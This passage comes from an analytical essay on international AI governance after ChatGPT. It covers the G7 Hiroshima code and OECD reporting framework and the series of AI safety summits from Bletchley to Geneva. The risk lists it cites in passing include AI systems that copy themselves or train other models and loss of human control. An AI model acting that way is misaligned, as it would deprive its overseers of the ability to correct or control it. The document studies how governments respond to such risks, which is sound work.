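ChatGPT only partly meets Birkland's definition of a focusing event. Its release was sudden for the public, but the technology had been developing for years. Image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney had already attracted attention in the summer of 2022, and Ryazanov and colleagues describe coverage of AI before November as historically high. Birkland warns about this kind of gradual build-up in technological change. The release was also rare, because it was the first time large numbers of people adopted a generative AI product, but chatbot releases soon became common as rivals brought out their own.

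The requirement of harm is harder to meet. No disaster accompanied the release, and millions of people turned to chatbots for entertainment, companionship and help with work. *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (Cheung, 2024) mentions some harms, including students who cheated on assignments and a lawyer who submitted a brief citing invented cases. Such harms do not usually lead heads of government to negotiate.

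Potential harm counts too, as it did in the Cuban missile crisis, but in 1962 nobody needed persuading that nuclear missiles could destroy cities. To expect a catastrophe after seeing ChatGPT, people also had to accept that AI would become much more powerful and that humans might fail to control it. Experts disputed these claims. Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the extinction statement. Roose noted that researchers who predicted severe disruption sometimes did not explain how it would happen.

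The possible harm from AI was also not confined to one place or one group with shared interests. Teachers worried about cheating, and Hollywood writers went on strike partly over the use of AI in scripts, but human extinction would affect everyone. Nuclear war would also have had enormous reach, but the missiles in Cuba were at known sites and had particular cities within range.

Officials and the public learned of ChatGPT at the same time, but the AI companies knew more than either. In October 2023 Sunak said that the only people testing the most capable models were those building them. The companies therefore largely kept their early advantage in presenting the problem.

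*Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2024) nevertheless calls the launch of ChatGPT and the spread of generative AI a focusing event, in the looser sense the term has in Kingdon's theory. It argues that the event accelerated the concentration of power in the largest technology companies. These companies can influence how people frame a problem, which political narratives gain support and which solutions look practical, according to the National University of Singapore's *Big tech doesn't just build the tools, it shapes the rules*. That would give them influence over all three of Kingdon's streams.

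The events of May 2023 fit this argument fairly well. Altman described the danger to the Senate, met political leaders and proposed licences and an international agency. But the industry did not act as a bloc. Most of the pressure behind the pause letter came from outside the leading labs, and Meta's leaders did not sign the extinction statement. Khanal and colleagues show why companies were well placed to exploit the attention, but that does not establish that the release met the stricter definition.

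### Whether the release or the warnings moved governments

An event can alarm governments because of how people describe it. *Breaking the deadlock* (Chatham House, 2026), a study of how crises could lead to better AI governance, concludes from its case studies that framing helps determine whether people see an incident as an isolated failure or as a bigger threat that calls for an exceptional response. The study advises officials to plan how they would explain an AI crisis to the public.

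*Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) applies a similar idea to Britain, using a policy analysis focused on the role of ideas. Cheung finds that the British government changed its approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis and to the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. The paper treats the ability to set the agenda in digital policy as a distinct form of power, which can reduce or worsen the technology's effects. In the 2024 essay, Cheung had argued that concern about human extinction should not push aside more mundane harms.

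The dates support Cheung's finding. Britain published its main policy paper on AI regulation on 29 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. In it, the government promised to "avoid heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). The government knew about ChatGPT and discussed foundation models in the paper, but judged it "premature" to regulate them. It also announced a £100 million taskforce to secure national capability in foundation models.

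By June Sunak had announced an international summit on AI safety, and the taskforce had turned towards safety under a new head, the entrepreneur Ian Hogarth, who had signed the pause letter. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both available before the March paper; the change since then was that more people, and more prominent ones, were giving warnings. In Parliament, the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the pause letter in arguing that companies should have to show that their systems are safe. Ritchie and colleagues, who favour regulating the most advanced AI, report that the three company heads discussed existential risk with Sunak in May and argued that Britain could lead a summit.

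Sunak also had a diplomatic reason to focus on existential risk. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, told ITPro Today that the prime minister wanted to avoid duplicating work in other forums such as the G7. The warnings may therefore have given a government seeking a global role a subject that nobody else had taken. Britain's change of approach had limits. Shortly before the summit, Sunak said that the country would not "rush to regulate". In February 2025, under a new government, Britain dropped its focus on AI safety and signed an agreement with Anthropic to help transform public services (Meyer, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, 2025).

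Warnings alone had achieved little before ChatGPT. The physicist Stephen Hawking said in 2014 that AI could end the human race, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book on the danger the same year. In 2018 a House of Lords committee judged the real risks of AI to be "far more mundane". The following year Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would bring "pink-eyed terminators", but his government continued to favour light regulation. Britain most likely changed its approach in 2023 because ChatGPT made the old warnings believable to politicians, while the people giving them directed attention to catastrophic risk.

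This explanation fits the United States and the EU less closely. The White House account of the May meeting mentions risks to safety, civil rights, privacy, jobs, democratic values and national security, but not extinction. Officials urged the companies to follow two sets of guidelines, one of which, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, dated from October 2022, before ChatGPT. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, did quote the extinction statement when she called for a global framework for AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Generative AI Poses Challenges for Europe* (2023). But the EU had begun negotiating its own AI law well before either open letter.

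The G7 governments also began their joint work on generative AI before the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement. Their leaders agreed to start the Hiroshima Process at a summit that ended on 21 May 2023, nine days before the statement.

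## The G7 Hiroshima Process and its code of conduct

Japan chaired the G7 in 2023 and hosted the Hiroshima summit. The group consists of the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Canada, and the European Union also takes part. Its leaders meet every year, and ministers hold their own meetings to prepare, so the seven governments did not need a new forum to discuss ChatGPT.

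### From April to December 2023

The digital ministers met in Takasaki, Japan, on 29 and 30 April. ChatGPT dominated the talks, according to Asia News Network (2023), and one participant called the discussions "very intense". Much of the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023) dealt with other subjects, such as data flows and submarine cables. VOV World reported that the ministers recognised a need to take stock soon of the opportunities and challenges of generative AI. They agreed to hold further discussions on it.

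Three weeks later the leaders launched the Hiroshima Process at their summit. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy body whose members are mostly rich democracies, spent July and August compiling a report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI, working from priorities in the leaders' communiqué. G7 members' main concerns included disinformation, privacy, intellectual property and safety.

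The ministers endorsed this report at an online meeting on 7 September. In their statement, they called a code of conduct for AI developers "one of the most urgent priorities for global society" and listed ten draft principles (G7, 2023). On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit, the leaders welcomed a finished code and a matching set of guiding principles, and called on developers to commit to applying the code (G7, 2023). President Biden issued an executive order on AI the same day.

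The code appeared 334 days after ChatGPT's release and 162 days after the Hiroshima summit ended. On 1 December, the ministers endorsed a wider policy framework, according to Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. The European Commission's *G7 Leaders’ Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023) lists the framework's four parts as an analysis of risks and opportunities, the guiding principles, the code and joint projects. The ministers had set out much the same four items in September.

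### Why the G7 could move quickly

The G7 had most of the code's content by 7 September. The ten draft principles became its first ten actions, in the same order and often in nearly the same words. The eleventh covers personal data and intellectual property, which the ministers had said they were still considering. Over the following weeks, some wording became firmer. The G7 cut "endeavor to" from "endeavor to identify and mitigate vulnerabilities" and added incident reporting to the item on sharing information. Other wording became softer, with companies now expected to watermark AI-generated content only "where technically feasible".

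In the code, the G7 describes its list of actions as building on the OECD's 2019 AI Principles. Transparency is one of the five principles for trustworthy AI, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), and countries outside the OECD, including Brazil, Egypt and Singapore, have also committed to the principles.

A closer model for the code was the set of voluntary commitments that seven American firms, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made to the White House on 21 July 2023. Their promises included testing their systems before release, protecting unreleased models from theft, reporting what their systems could and could not do, and helping users recognise AI-generated content. All of these promises have counterparts in the G7 code. Inflection AI, another of the seven firms, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code built on the July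 commitments and extended them beyond the United States. The company had an interest in seeing its own promises become the international standard, but the overlap in content supports its account. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream already held many proposals, some of which the leading developers had accepted.

Japan's government also wanted a result. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) names Yoichi Iida, an official at Japan's communications ministry, as a driving force behind the process. Italy was due to take over the G7 chair in January 2024, which gave the government a reason to finish by the end of 2023.

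The participants were allies, and did not include China or Russia, but they disagreed about regulation. The EU was completing a binding AI law, while the United States relied heavily on voluntary promises. In September the ministers accommodated both approaches by allowing each jurisdiction to apply the principles through laws, voluntary commitments or a mixture, and the final code has a similar clause. No government had to change its laws or ask a legislature to ratify anything.

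### The eleven actions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is eight pages long. Each action in it begins with one or more verbs.

| Action | Opening words | What the action covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Take appropriate measures" | Identifying, evaluating and reducing risks before and after release, including through independent testing |
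| 2 | "Identify and mitigate" | Vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release |
| 3 | "Publicly report" | What systems can do, their limits and their appropriate uses |
| 4 | "Work towards" | Sharing information and reporting incidents among companies, governments and researchers |
| 5 | "Develop, implement and disclose" | Policies on governance and risk management |
| 6 | "Invest in and implement" | Physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders |
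| 7 | "Develop and deploy" | Watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated content |
| 8 | "Prioritize" | Research and investment to reduce risks |
| 9 | "Prioritize" | AI systems for problems such as climate change, health and education |
| 10 | "Advance" | International technical standards |
| 11 | "Implement" | Measures on data quality, personal data and intellectual property |

Some of these verbs describe conduct that an outsider could check, like publishing a report on a new model. Others, such as "work towards", are so loose that a company could hardly fail to comply.

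The first action is the most detailed. Under it, developers should test for seven kinds of risk, including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The G7 sets no level at which any of these risks should stop a release. The closest the code comes to a ban is a statement that organisations "should not" develop or deploy systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights, but it does not define "substantial" or appoint anyone to decide what counts. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) similarly criticises the code and other government policies on transparency because they do not specify how precisely developers must report figures or set standards for reporting test results.

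The G7 addressed the code to organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems, mainly companies but also universities and public bodies. Most of its explanatory text sets out what they "should" do or what the G7 "encourages" them to do. The word "must" appears once, in a sentence about duties that states already have under human rights law. In the test ban treaty, by contrast, the governments accepted new duties themselves. The G7 governments' main new promise in the code was to develop proposals for monitoring it.

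The code is voluntary and sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. It provides for no inspector and no complaints procedure. The G7 presented it as guidance for companies to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches".

### The OECD reporting framework

Monitoring took much longer to arrange than the code had taken to write. In March 2024, under Italy's chairmanship, the G7 ministers committed to develop the monitoring with the OECD's help. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched the reporting framework on 7 February 2025, more than 15 months after the code. The framework had 39 questions in seven sections, and companies could answer at any length.

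The OECD checks that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links. It does not verify the substance of the answers, as the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* explains. A listing on its website does not certify that a company complies with the code. The OECD may remove a company from the list if it misses an annual report, gives inaccurate information or acts inconsistently with its report. This is the only sanction, and it does not apply to companies that have never reported.

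Nineteen organisations had reported by the end of April 2025, and 25 by the end of the first round. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, several large Japanese companies, and a preparatory school in South Korea. Meta and the French developer Mistral AI had helped shape the questionnaire, but neither reported in that round. No Chinese company reported either. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists reports ranging from 9 to 60 pages. Microsoft's was the longest, and Anthropic's was 10 pages.

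### Whether reporting changed conduct

The OECD (2025) gave a favourable assessment in its analysis of the first 20 reports, saying that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. Some developers of highly capable models described capability thresholds, levels of performance at which they would add safeguards. Large firms were also testing watermarks and similar tools, though few organisations had adopted them. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a commentary on the same analysis, pointed to a "cultural shift" towards voluntary openness. But both pieces relied on what the companies had written about themselves.

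Ema and colleagues offer better evidence of an effect inside companies. They interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 reporting organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Many said that preparing the report had made departments coordinate and reflect on their practices. Others had mostly reorganised information that was already public, which suggests their reports described existing conduct without changing it. The interviewees had usually written the reports themselves, and all came from companies that had chosen to take part.

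Bogen and colleagues, from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, reviewed 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. They consider the framework an important step in international AI governance, but found most answers general and hard to verify. Companies rarely distinguished between measures already in place and those they were planning. They described safety tests without giving error rates or other results. Some of the large model developers, which face the most public scrutiny and had the resources to write the fullest answers, referred readers to their own policy documents and were vague about how the policies worked in practice.

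The lack of test results is partly due to the questionnaire, which often asked whether an organisation did something but not how. The OECD also designed the framework to document and compare companies' approaches, not to judge how well they worked, so the lack of results does not show that the tests were poor.

The survey is less informative than the review of the reports, because Bogen and colleagues recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack. They also disclose that Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and that one of the researchers now works for Amazon's cloud business. These ties might have led them to go easy on the companies, so their criticisms are more credible.

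Companies that defend the framework stress its practical uses. Salesforce, an American software company, argues in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that a common report reduces fragmentation between countries' rules and can help a firm compete. That could give companies a reason to improve without the threat of punishment, but only if customers can tell good practice from bad, and the reports are hard to compare. When Ema and colleagues presented a sample ranking to participants, some objected strongly. The OECD commentary explains that a ranking might penalise honesty and discourage companies from reporting. This concern is reasonable for a voluntary scheme, but without comparisons a company with weak practices has little to fear from publishing a report.

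The evidence suggests that reporting helped some companies to organise and explain their safety work, but it cannot establish that the code changed how any company builds or releases AI models. The studies did not measure what the companies did beforehand, and many of the reported practices may have come from the White House commitments, national laws or the companies' own policies.

### The process in late 2026

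The OECD launched a revised questionnaire on 28 May 2026. Several questions now combine tick boxes with written explanations, which makes the answers easier to compare, and companies can concentrate on the questions that suit their role. The OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Google and Anthropic, which both reported in 2025, were not on that list, though companies could report without a pledge.

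Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. The new version also includes questions about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December, found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Twenty of those 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight described assessments that covered the tools, data and other systems an agent could reach as well as the model itself.

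Support among governments has grown faster than reporting by companies. The Friends Group, a voluntary group of governments that support the Hiroshima Process, had 69 countries and the EU as members by August 2026. Members do not have to make their companies report. Bogen and colleagues found in January that the eligibility rules did not allow organisations from 13 member countries, including Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates, to report.

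G7 digital ministers discussed the most advanced AI models again at an online meeting on 20 October 2026. The French chair's statement listed loss of control over AI and its misuse for cyberattacks and weapons among the risks, according to the Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). The ministers discussed measures that developers could take before and after release, and how governments could better coordinate their sharing of information about incidents. They considered a high-level group to connect the G7's separate work on digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs, but did not decide to create one. The chair's statement still relied on developers to cooperate voluntarily.

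## The Bletchley summit, its declaration and the summits that followed

China and the United States both agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. Two days earlier, the G7 had finished its code of conduct without China. Britain had announced the Bletchley summit less than five months before it began.

### How Britain prepared the summit

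Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, the day before he met President Biden in Washington. ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) reported that he hoped to create a global AI regulator based in Britain and a research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Inquirer's *Britain to host first global summit on artificial intelligence safety* (2023) noted that the announcement gave no date for the summit. Verdict (2023) reported that Sunak had to explain why the United States would listen to a "mid-sized nation", and that he answered that Britain was a global leader in AI.

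Sunak had other motives besides avoiding a repeat of the G7's work. Matt Clifford, one of the organisers, said in ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, an interview from the months after the summit, that Sunak also believed there was little time to act and that Britain was small and nimble enough to move first. Clifford thought it helped that the AI company DeepMind was based in London, because ministers could talk to its researchers. Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, suggests less high-minded reasons. After Brexit, the government wanted to show that it could offer a more flexible alternative to the EU's rules, and Sunak may have been thinking of his legacy.

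Sunak chose two envoys to negotiate with other governments and the companies. Clifford was a technology investor who chaired ARIA, a British public agency that funds research, and Jonathan Black was an official who had represented Britain in G7 and G20 negotiations. Sunak's AI adviser, Henry de Zoete, led the overall British approach, according to Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Clifford worked on the summit for only ten weeks before it opened. The government announced the venue and dates on 24 August, according to Bletchley Park's *UK to host world first summit on artificial intelligence safety in November* (2023). The venue, Bletchley Park, was the centre of British codebreaking in the Second World War.

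On 4 September the government published five objectives: a shared understanding of the risks, a process for international collaboration, safety measures for individual organisations, joint research, and a showcase for the benefits of AI. They did not include a treaty or the global regulator that Sunak had hoped for in June.

The most disputed decision was to invite China. Clifford says the government decided early on that an international conversation about AI governance would not be credible without China. Many Conservatives disagreed. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to ask him to reconsider and stressed the need to work with allies, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). Sunak replied in a speech on 26 October that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

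China was easier to persuade than the British had expected. Clifford, who travelled to Beijing for the talks, describes them as "pushing on an open door". Researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence showed him a list of dangers much like Britain's, including AI systems that copy themselves or help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Chinese officials were keen for their country's academics and companies to attend.

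Clifford also thinks the timing was lucky. In late 2023 China felt far behind in AI, and American restrictions on the sale of advanced chips seemed to be working. He argues that China might have seen no reason to take part if it had felt ahead. By the time of the interview, Chinese confidence had recovered enough that he doubted even the same modest text would have been possible that May. *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) reports a similar point from Bill Drexel, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security. He said that if Chinese leaders thought they could not keep up, they might favour strict international rules that would also slow the United States.

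The chip restrictions could also have kept China away. On 17 October, two weeks before the summit, the US Department of Commerce tightened them, and China's foreign ministry accused Washington of violating the principles of competition. China still sent its vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, who shared the stage at the opening session with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. Wu said that all nations had the right to develop and use AI, which Drexel took as a reference to the restrictions.

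Officials had almost certainly settled the declaration before the delegates met. *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (James and Suleiman, 2023) reports that Britain published it on the summit's opening day, already agreed with China and the United States. The day's programme consisted of speeches and round tables on different kinds of risk. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended that day and thought "summit" was the wrong word. In *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* (Blavatnik School of Government), he writes that Europeans associate it with exhausted leaders arguing over a binding text until four in the morning. He considered Bletchley more of a conference, which was never going to produce such a text.

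### What the governments agreed

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) is about two pages long. In it, the attending governments mostly "recognise", "affirm", "resolve" or "encourage", and their choice of verbs shows how much they were willing to commit to.

The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration went furthest in describing the danger. They saw particular risks at the "frontier" of AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, along with some narrower systems that could cause harm. The risks could come from deliberate misuse or from a failure to keep AI in line with human intent. The governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and they saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from these models' most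 significant capabilities. Five months after the extinction statement, governments including the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, had accepted a milder version of its warning.

The text does not mention extinction, however, or military uses of AI. It also covers at length the benefits of AI and familiar problems such as bias and privacy. This made it easier for countries with different worries to agree, since each could find its own concern there.

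The governments resolved to work together to ensure that AI is safe and "human-centric", to intensify their cooperation on frontier AI, to support an international network of research on its safety, and to keep up a global dialogue. They came closest to promising action against a dangerous model when they resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks through existing forums and future summits. They did not describe any action or decide who would judge when it was appropriate. The only future date they gave was 2024, when they planned to meet again.

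The declaration's wording on companies is weaker still. The governments affirmed that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring their safety, including by testing them. They also encouraged "all relevant actors" to be open about their plans to measure and reduce harmful capabilities. The G7 code is much more demanding, with eleven actions for the same companies.

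Much of the remaining wording allows for national differences. The phrase "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" appears twice, once on how countries classify risks and once on their safety policies. "As appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in total. The governments planned to build "respective" policies and to consider the importance of a "pro-innovation" approach. The EU, the United States and China could therefore each keep their own approach to regulation.

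The declaration also lacks the treaty clauses that would cover entry into force, withdrawal or disputes, and it does not provide for verification. The list at the end is headed "The countries represented were", although news reports said the governments had signed it. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit.

### The testing statement of 2 November

On the second day, a smaller group of leaders and company heads met in private and agreed on a separate statement about testing. Clifford says the British had always planned two layers, a global one that they expected to be "thin" and one among Western countries that was "quite thick and getting thicker". The declaration belonged to the first layer and the testing statement to the second.

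The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the European Union and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It also lists ten companies or company divisions, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. China is not listed, although the British technology secretary met Wu separately at Bletchley Park that day. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023) praises Britain for bringing China, Brazil, India and Indonesia into the commitment on testing, but none of the four is on the British list.

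The statement is more specific than anything in the declaration. The participants wanted the next generation of models tested before and after release for dangers to national security and public safety and for harm to society. Governments recognised that they had a growing role in making sure outsiders test the models developed in their own countries. In practice, this gave most of the work to the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

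The promises are loose. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in their own capacity for testing, and they "will plan to" collaborate and share results where they can do so safely. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), published the same day, words them more firmly. There, countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing" before release, and the companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models. Neither document specifies how much access testers would get or what would happen if a model failed. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, also found few details on the early access that Sunak had announced.

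The chair's summary also records ideas that participants raised but did not adopt. Several said that voluntary commitments would need a legal or regulatory footing "in due course". Others suggested that governments might presume a model dangerous until its developer had shown it to be safe, so that it would have to pass "gates" before release. Some proposed that governments test models during training and set standards for how often a system may fail. Participants agreed to return to these ideas at later summits.

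At the closing press conference, Sunak said that the summit's achievements would "tip the balance in favor of humanity" (Kinnard, 2023, *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*). Gill was more modest, judging that the results were limited in focus but would have looked like the upper end of what was plausible two weeks earlier, especially as Britain did not know until very late which important guests would come.

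### The institutes, the scientific report and Seoul

The Bletchley summit's most lasting results were a research report and a new kind of government body. Britain turned its AI taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models and studies their risks, and the United States announced its own institute the same week. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024) calls the institutes the most concrete outcome of the process and reports that Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea had also set them up by the autumn of 2024. By then, the American institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on research and testing.

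None of the institutes was a regulator, and companies gave them access by agreement. Brookings noted that the institutes still had no common risk thresholds or testing standards. Their priorities also changed with their governments. In 2025 Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, which became the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

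The report began as a British initiative that all the countries at Bletchley welcomed. Britain asked Yoshua Bengio to lead a group of academics writing it, with advice from a panel of representatives from the participating countries. An interim version was ready for the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026, shortly before the summits in Paris and Delhi. The report's model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose assessments give climate negotiators a common account of the science. Brookings warned that AI changes much faster than the climate, so a slow, formal assessment could be out of date by the time it appeared.

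At Seoul, governments got more specific promises from companies than they had at Bletchley. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, to define the level of risk it would consider "intolerable", and not to release a model that exceeded it. In other respects, Brookings found the commitments less detailed than the White House promises of July 2023 or the G7 code. But neither earlier text included a commitment to name a point at which companies would stop. The companies would set that point themselves, and nobody else could enforce it.

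The signatories included a Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. The Chinese government sent a delegation to Seoul but did not sign the Seoul Declaration, although its signature had made the Bletchley Declaration unusual only six months earlier. Brookings could not establish the reason, but suggested that China might be reluctant to support arrangements it saw as centred on the West. Clifford's explanation would also fit, since China had become more confident in its own AI industry by then.

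Ten countries and the EU also agreed at Seoul to build an international network of safety institutes. As at Bletchley, the closest cooperation was among a small number of mostly Western countries and their allies.

### Paris, Delhi and the plans for Geneva

France widened the agenda for the third summit, in February 2025, to include subjects such as the future of work, innovation and culture. Shortly before the event, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) had warned in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that too broad an agenda could entangle the series in other disputes, when no other forum dealt specifically with the most capable AI systems. They also pointed out that the summits were improvised, with no permanent staff, and that later hosts might know less about advanced AI than Britain did. Two of them, de Zoete and Bengio, had helped to create the series and could be expected to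 value its original purpose.

The Paris statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI was the third declaration in the series and was no more binding than the first. About 60 countries and international organisations supported it, including China, but the United States and Britain refused to sign. The US vice president, J. D. Vance, warned in his speech at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government, which had founded the series, complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

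India brought the United States, Britain and China back together in February 2026. In *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Nolan (2026) counted 88 countries and organisations behind the declaration when it appeared, a day later than expected. The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now has 90 countries, including Russia and Iran, as well as the EU and a UN agricultural fund.

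These governments agreed to less in this text than in the Bletchley Declaration. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk" or "safety". It covers access to AI, economic growth, science, skills and energy use. In the section on security, the governments recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", and elsewhere they mostly "take note of" platforms, playbooks and guiding principles. As at Bletchley, officials had prepared the text in advance. A revised draft that the Council of the EU circulated has the same conclusion as the final version, with the letters A, B and C in place of the endorsing countries' names.

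In Delhi, companies also made voluntary commitments to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test those systems better in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this had reached the official outcome. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, rejected centralised oversight of AI and encouraged other countries to build on American technology, so his government's support for the declaration did not mean it was interested in common rules.

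Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss government plans to focus on the opportunities of AI and on its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). This would return safety to the agenda, though as one of two priorities. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of CERN, is leading the preparations, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

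The United Nations has set up its own process, which is open to all its members. In August 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution creating a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had described the planned panel as building on the report that Britain funded. The Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 over American objections. The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva that July. The Swiss environment minister, Albert Rösti, argued there that AI governance must put people at the centre, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue is a forum for governments, but neither can impose obligations on countries or companies.

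### A first step or a substitute

People who attended or helped with the Bletchley summit tended to see it as a beginning. Cuéllar wrote a week later that it had laid the foundations for an international AI safety regime. He was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, which had advised the British government and argued for both the scientific panel and the testing commitment, so he was partly assessing his own organisation's work. Martin thought Bletchley had produced the outlines of a global governance framework and, just as usefully, a group of officials with deadlines to meet. Clifford made the smaller claim that language agreed while China was willing to talk could serve as a bridge to a time when it was less willing.

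Others doubted that the agreement would lead to anything harder. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, suggested to Clifford that Bletchley was the easy case, because governments can readily agree that a new technology matters but run into difficulty when they try to set limits. Clifford conceded the point. Drexel thought the United States and China were unlikely to cooperate while Washington was waging something close to "economic war" on China's AI industry. He also suggested that joining safety discussions might simply buy Beijing time.

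A more serious charge is that declarations replace binding rules by letting governments appear to act while they put off harder decisions. Sunak gave critics some grounds for saying so. In June he hoped for a global regulator, in October he said Britain would not "rush to regulate", and in November he launched an institute with no power over companies.

Participants at Bletchley predicted that voluntary commitments would need a legal footing, but three summits later the governments in the series had not provided one. If Bletchley had been a first step towards a binding agreement, the later texts should have become more demanding, or at least kept the same countries together. Seoul partly fits, because companies there promised a gate that a model must pass before release, an idea that participants at Bletchley had left for later. But China had already dropped out of the declaration by then.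 The United States and Britain dropped out at Paris, and all three countries agreed at Delhi to a text that avoided the subject of catastrophic harm. Stuart Russell still said in Delhi that he hoped the new commitments were "the beginning of a process" leading to binding international agreements.

The summits did lead indirectly to binding rules. Velasco and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, built on commitments from the earlier summits. Gill had written in 2023 that voluntary arrangements could quickly become regulatory requirements in the United States and Europe. Summit promises can therefore acquire legal force once a legislature takes them up. This creates duties for companies within one jurisdiction, but it does not bind the American or Chinese government.

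The evidence that the declaration replaced a binding agreement is also weak. Some government would have had to be ready to negotiate such an agreement, and in 2023 neither the United States nor China had proposed a treaty on frontier AI. Martin argues that the alternative to Bletchley was no meeting at all. The declaration did not stop governments from working on binding rules elsewhere. At the summit, Britain and other countries welcomed the Council of Europe's negotiations on an AI treaty, and the EU passed its AI Act the following year.

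The charge is stronger against the later summits. By 2026 the series had a large membership and a regular schedule, and host governments had learned that they could get nearly everyone to agree by leaving out whatever divided them. A government that opposed common rules, as the United States did in Delhi, could endorse the result without giving anything up.

Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, was hopeful in 2023 that the United States and China could cooperate on AI even if the summits never led to a treaty. He expected this cooperation to be limited, like that of the United States and the Soviet Union, which had worked together against the spread of nuclear weapons without becoming friends. He saw the summits as a complement to direct talks between Washington and Beijing. In September 2026, the two countries agreed through direct talks to set up an incident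 channel.

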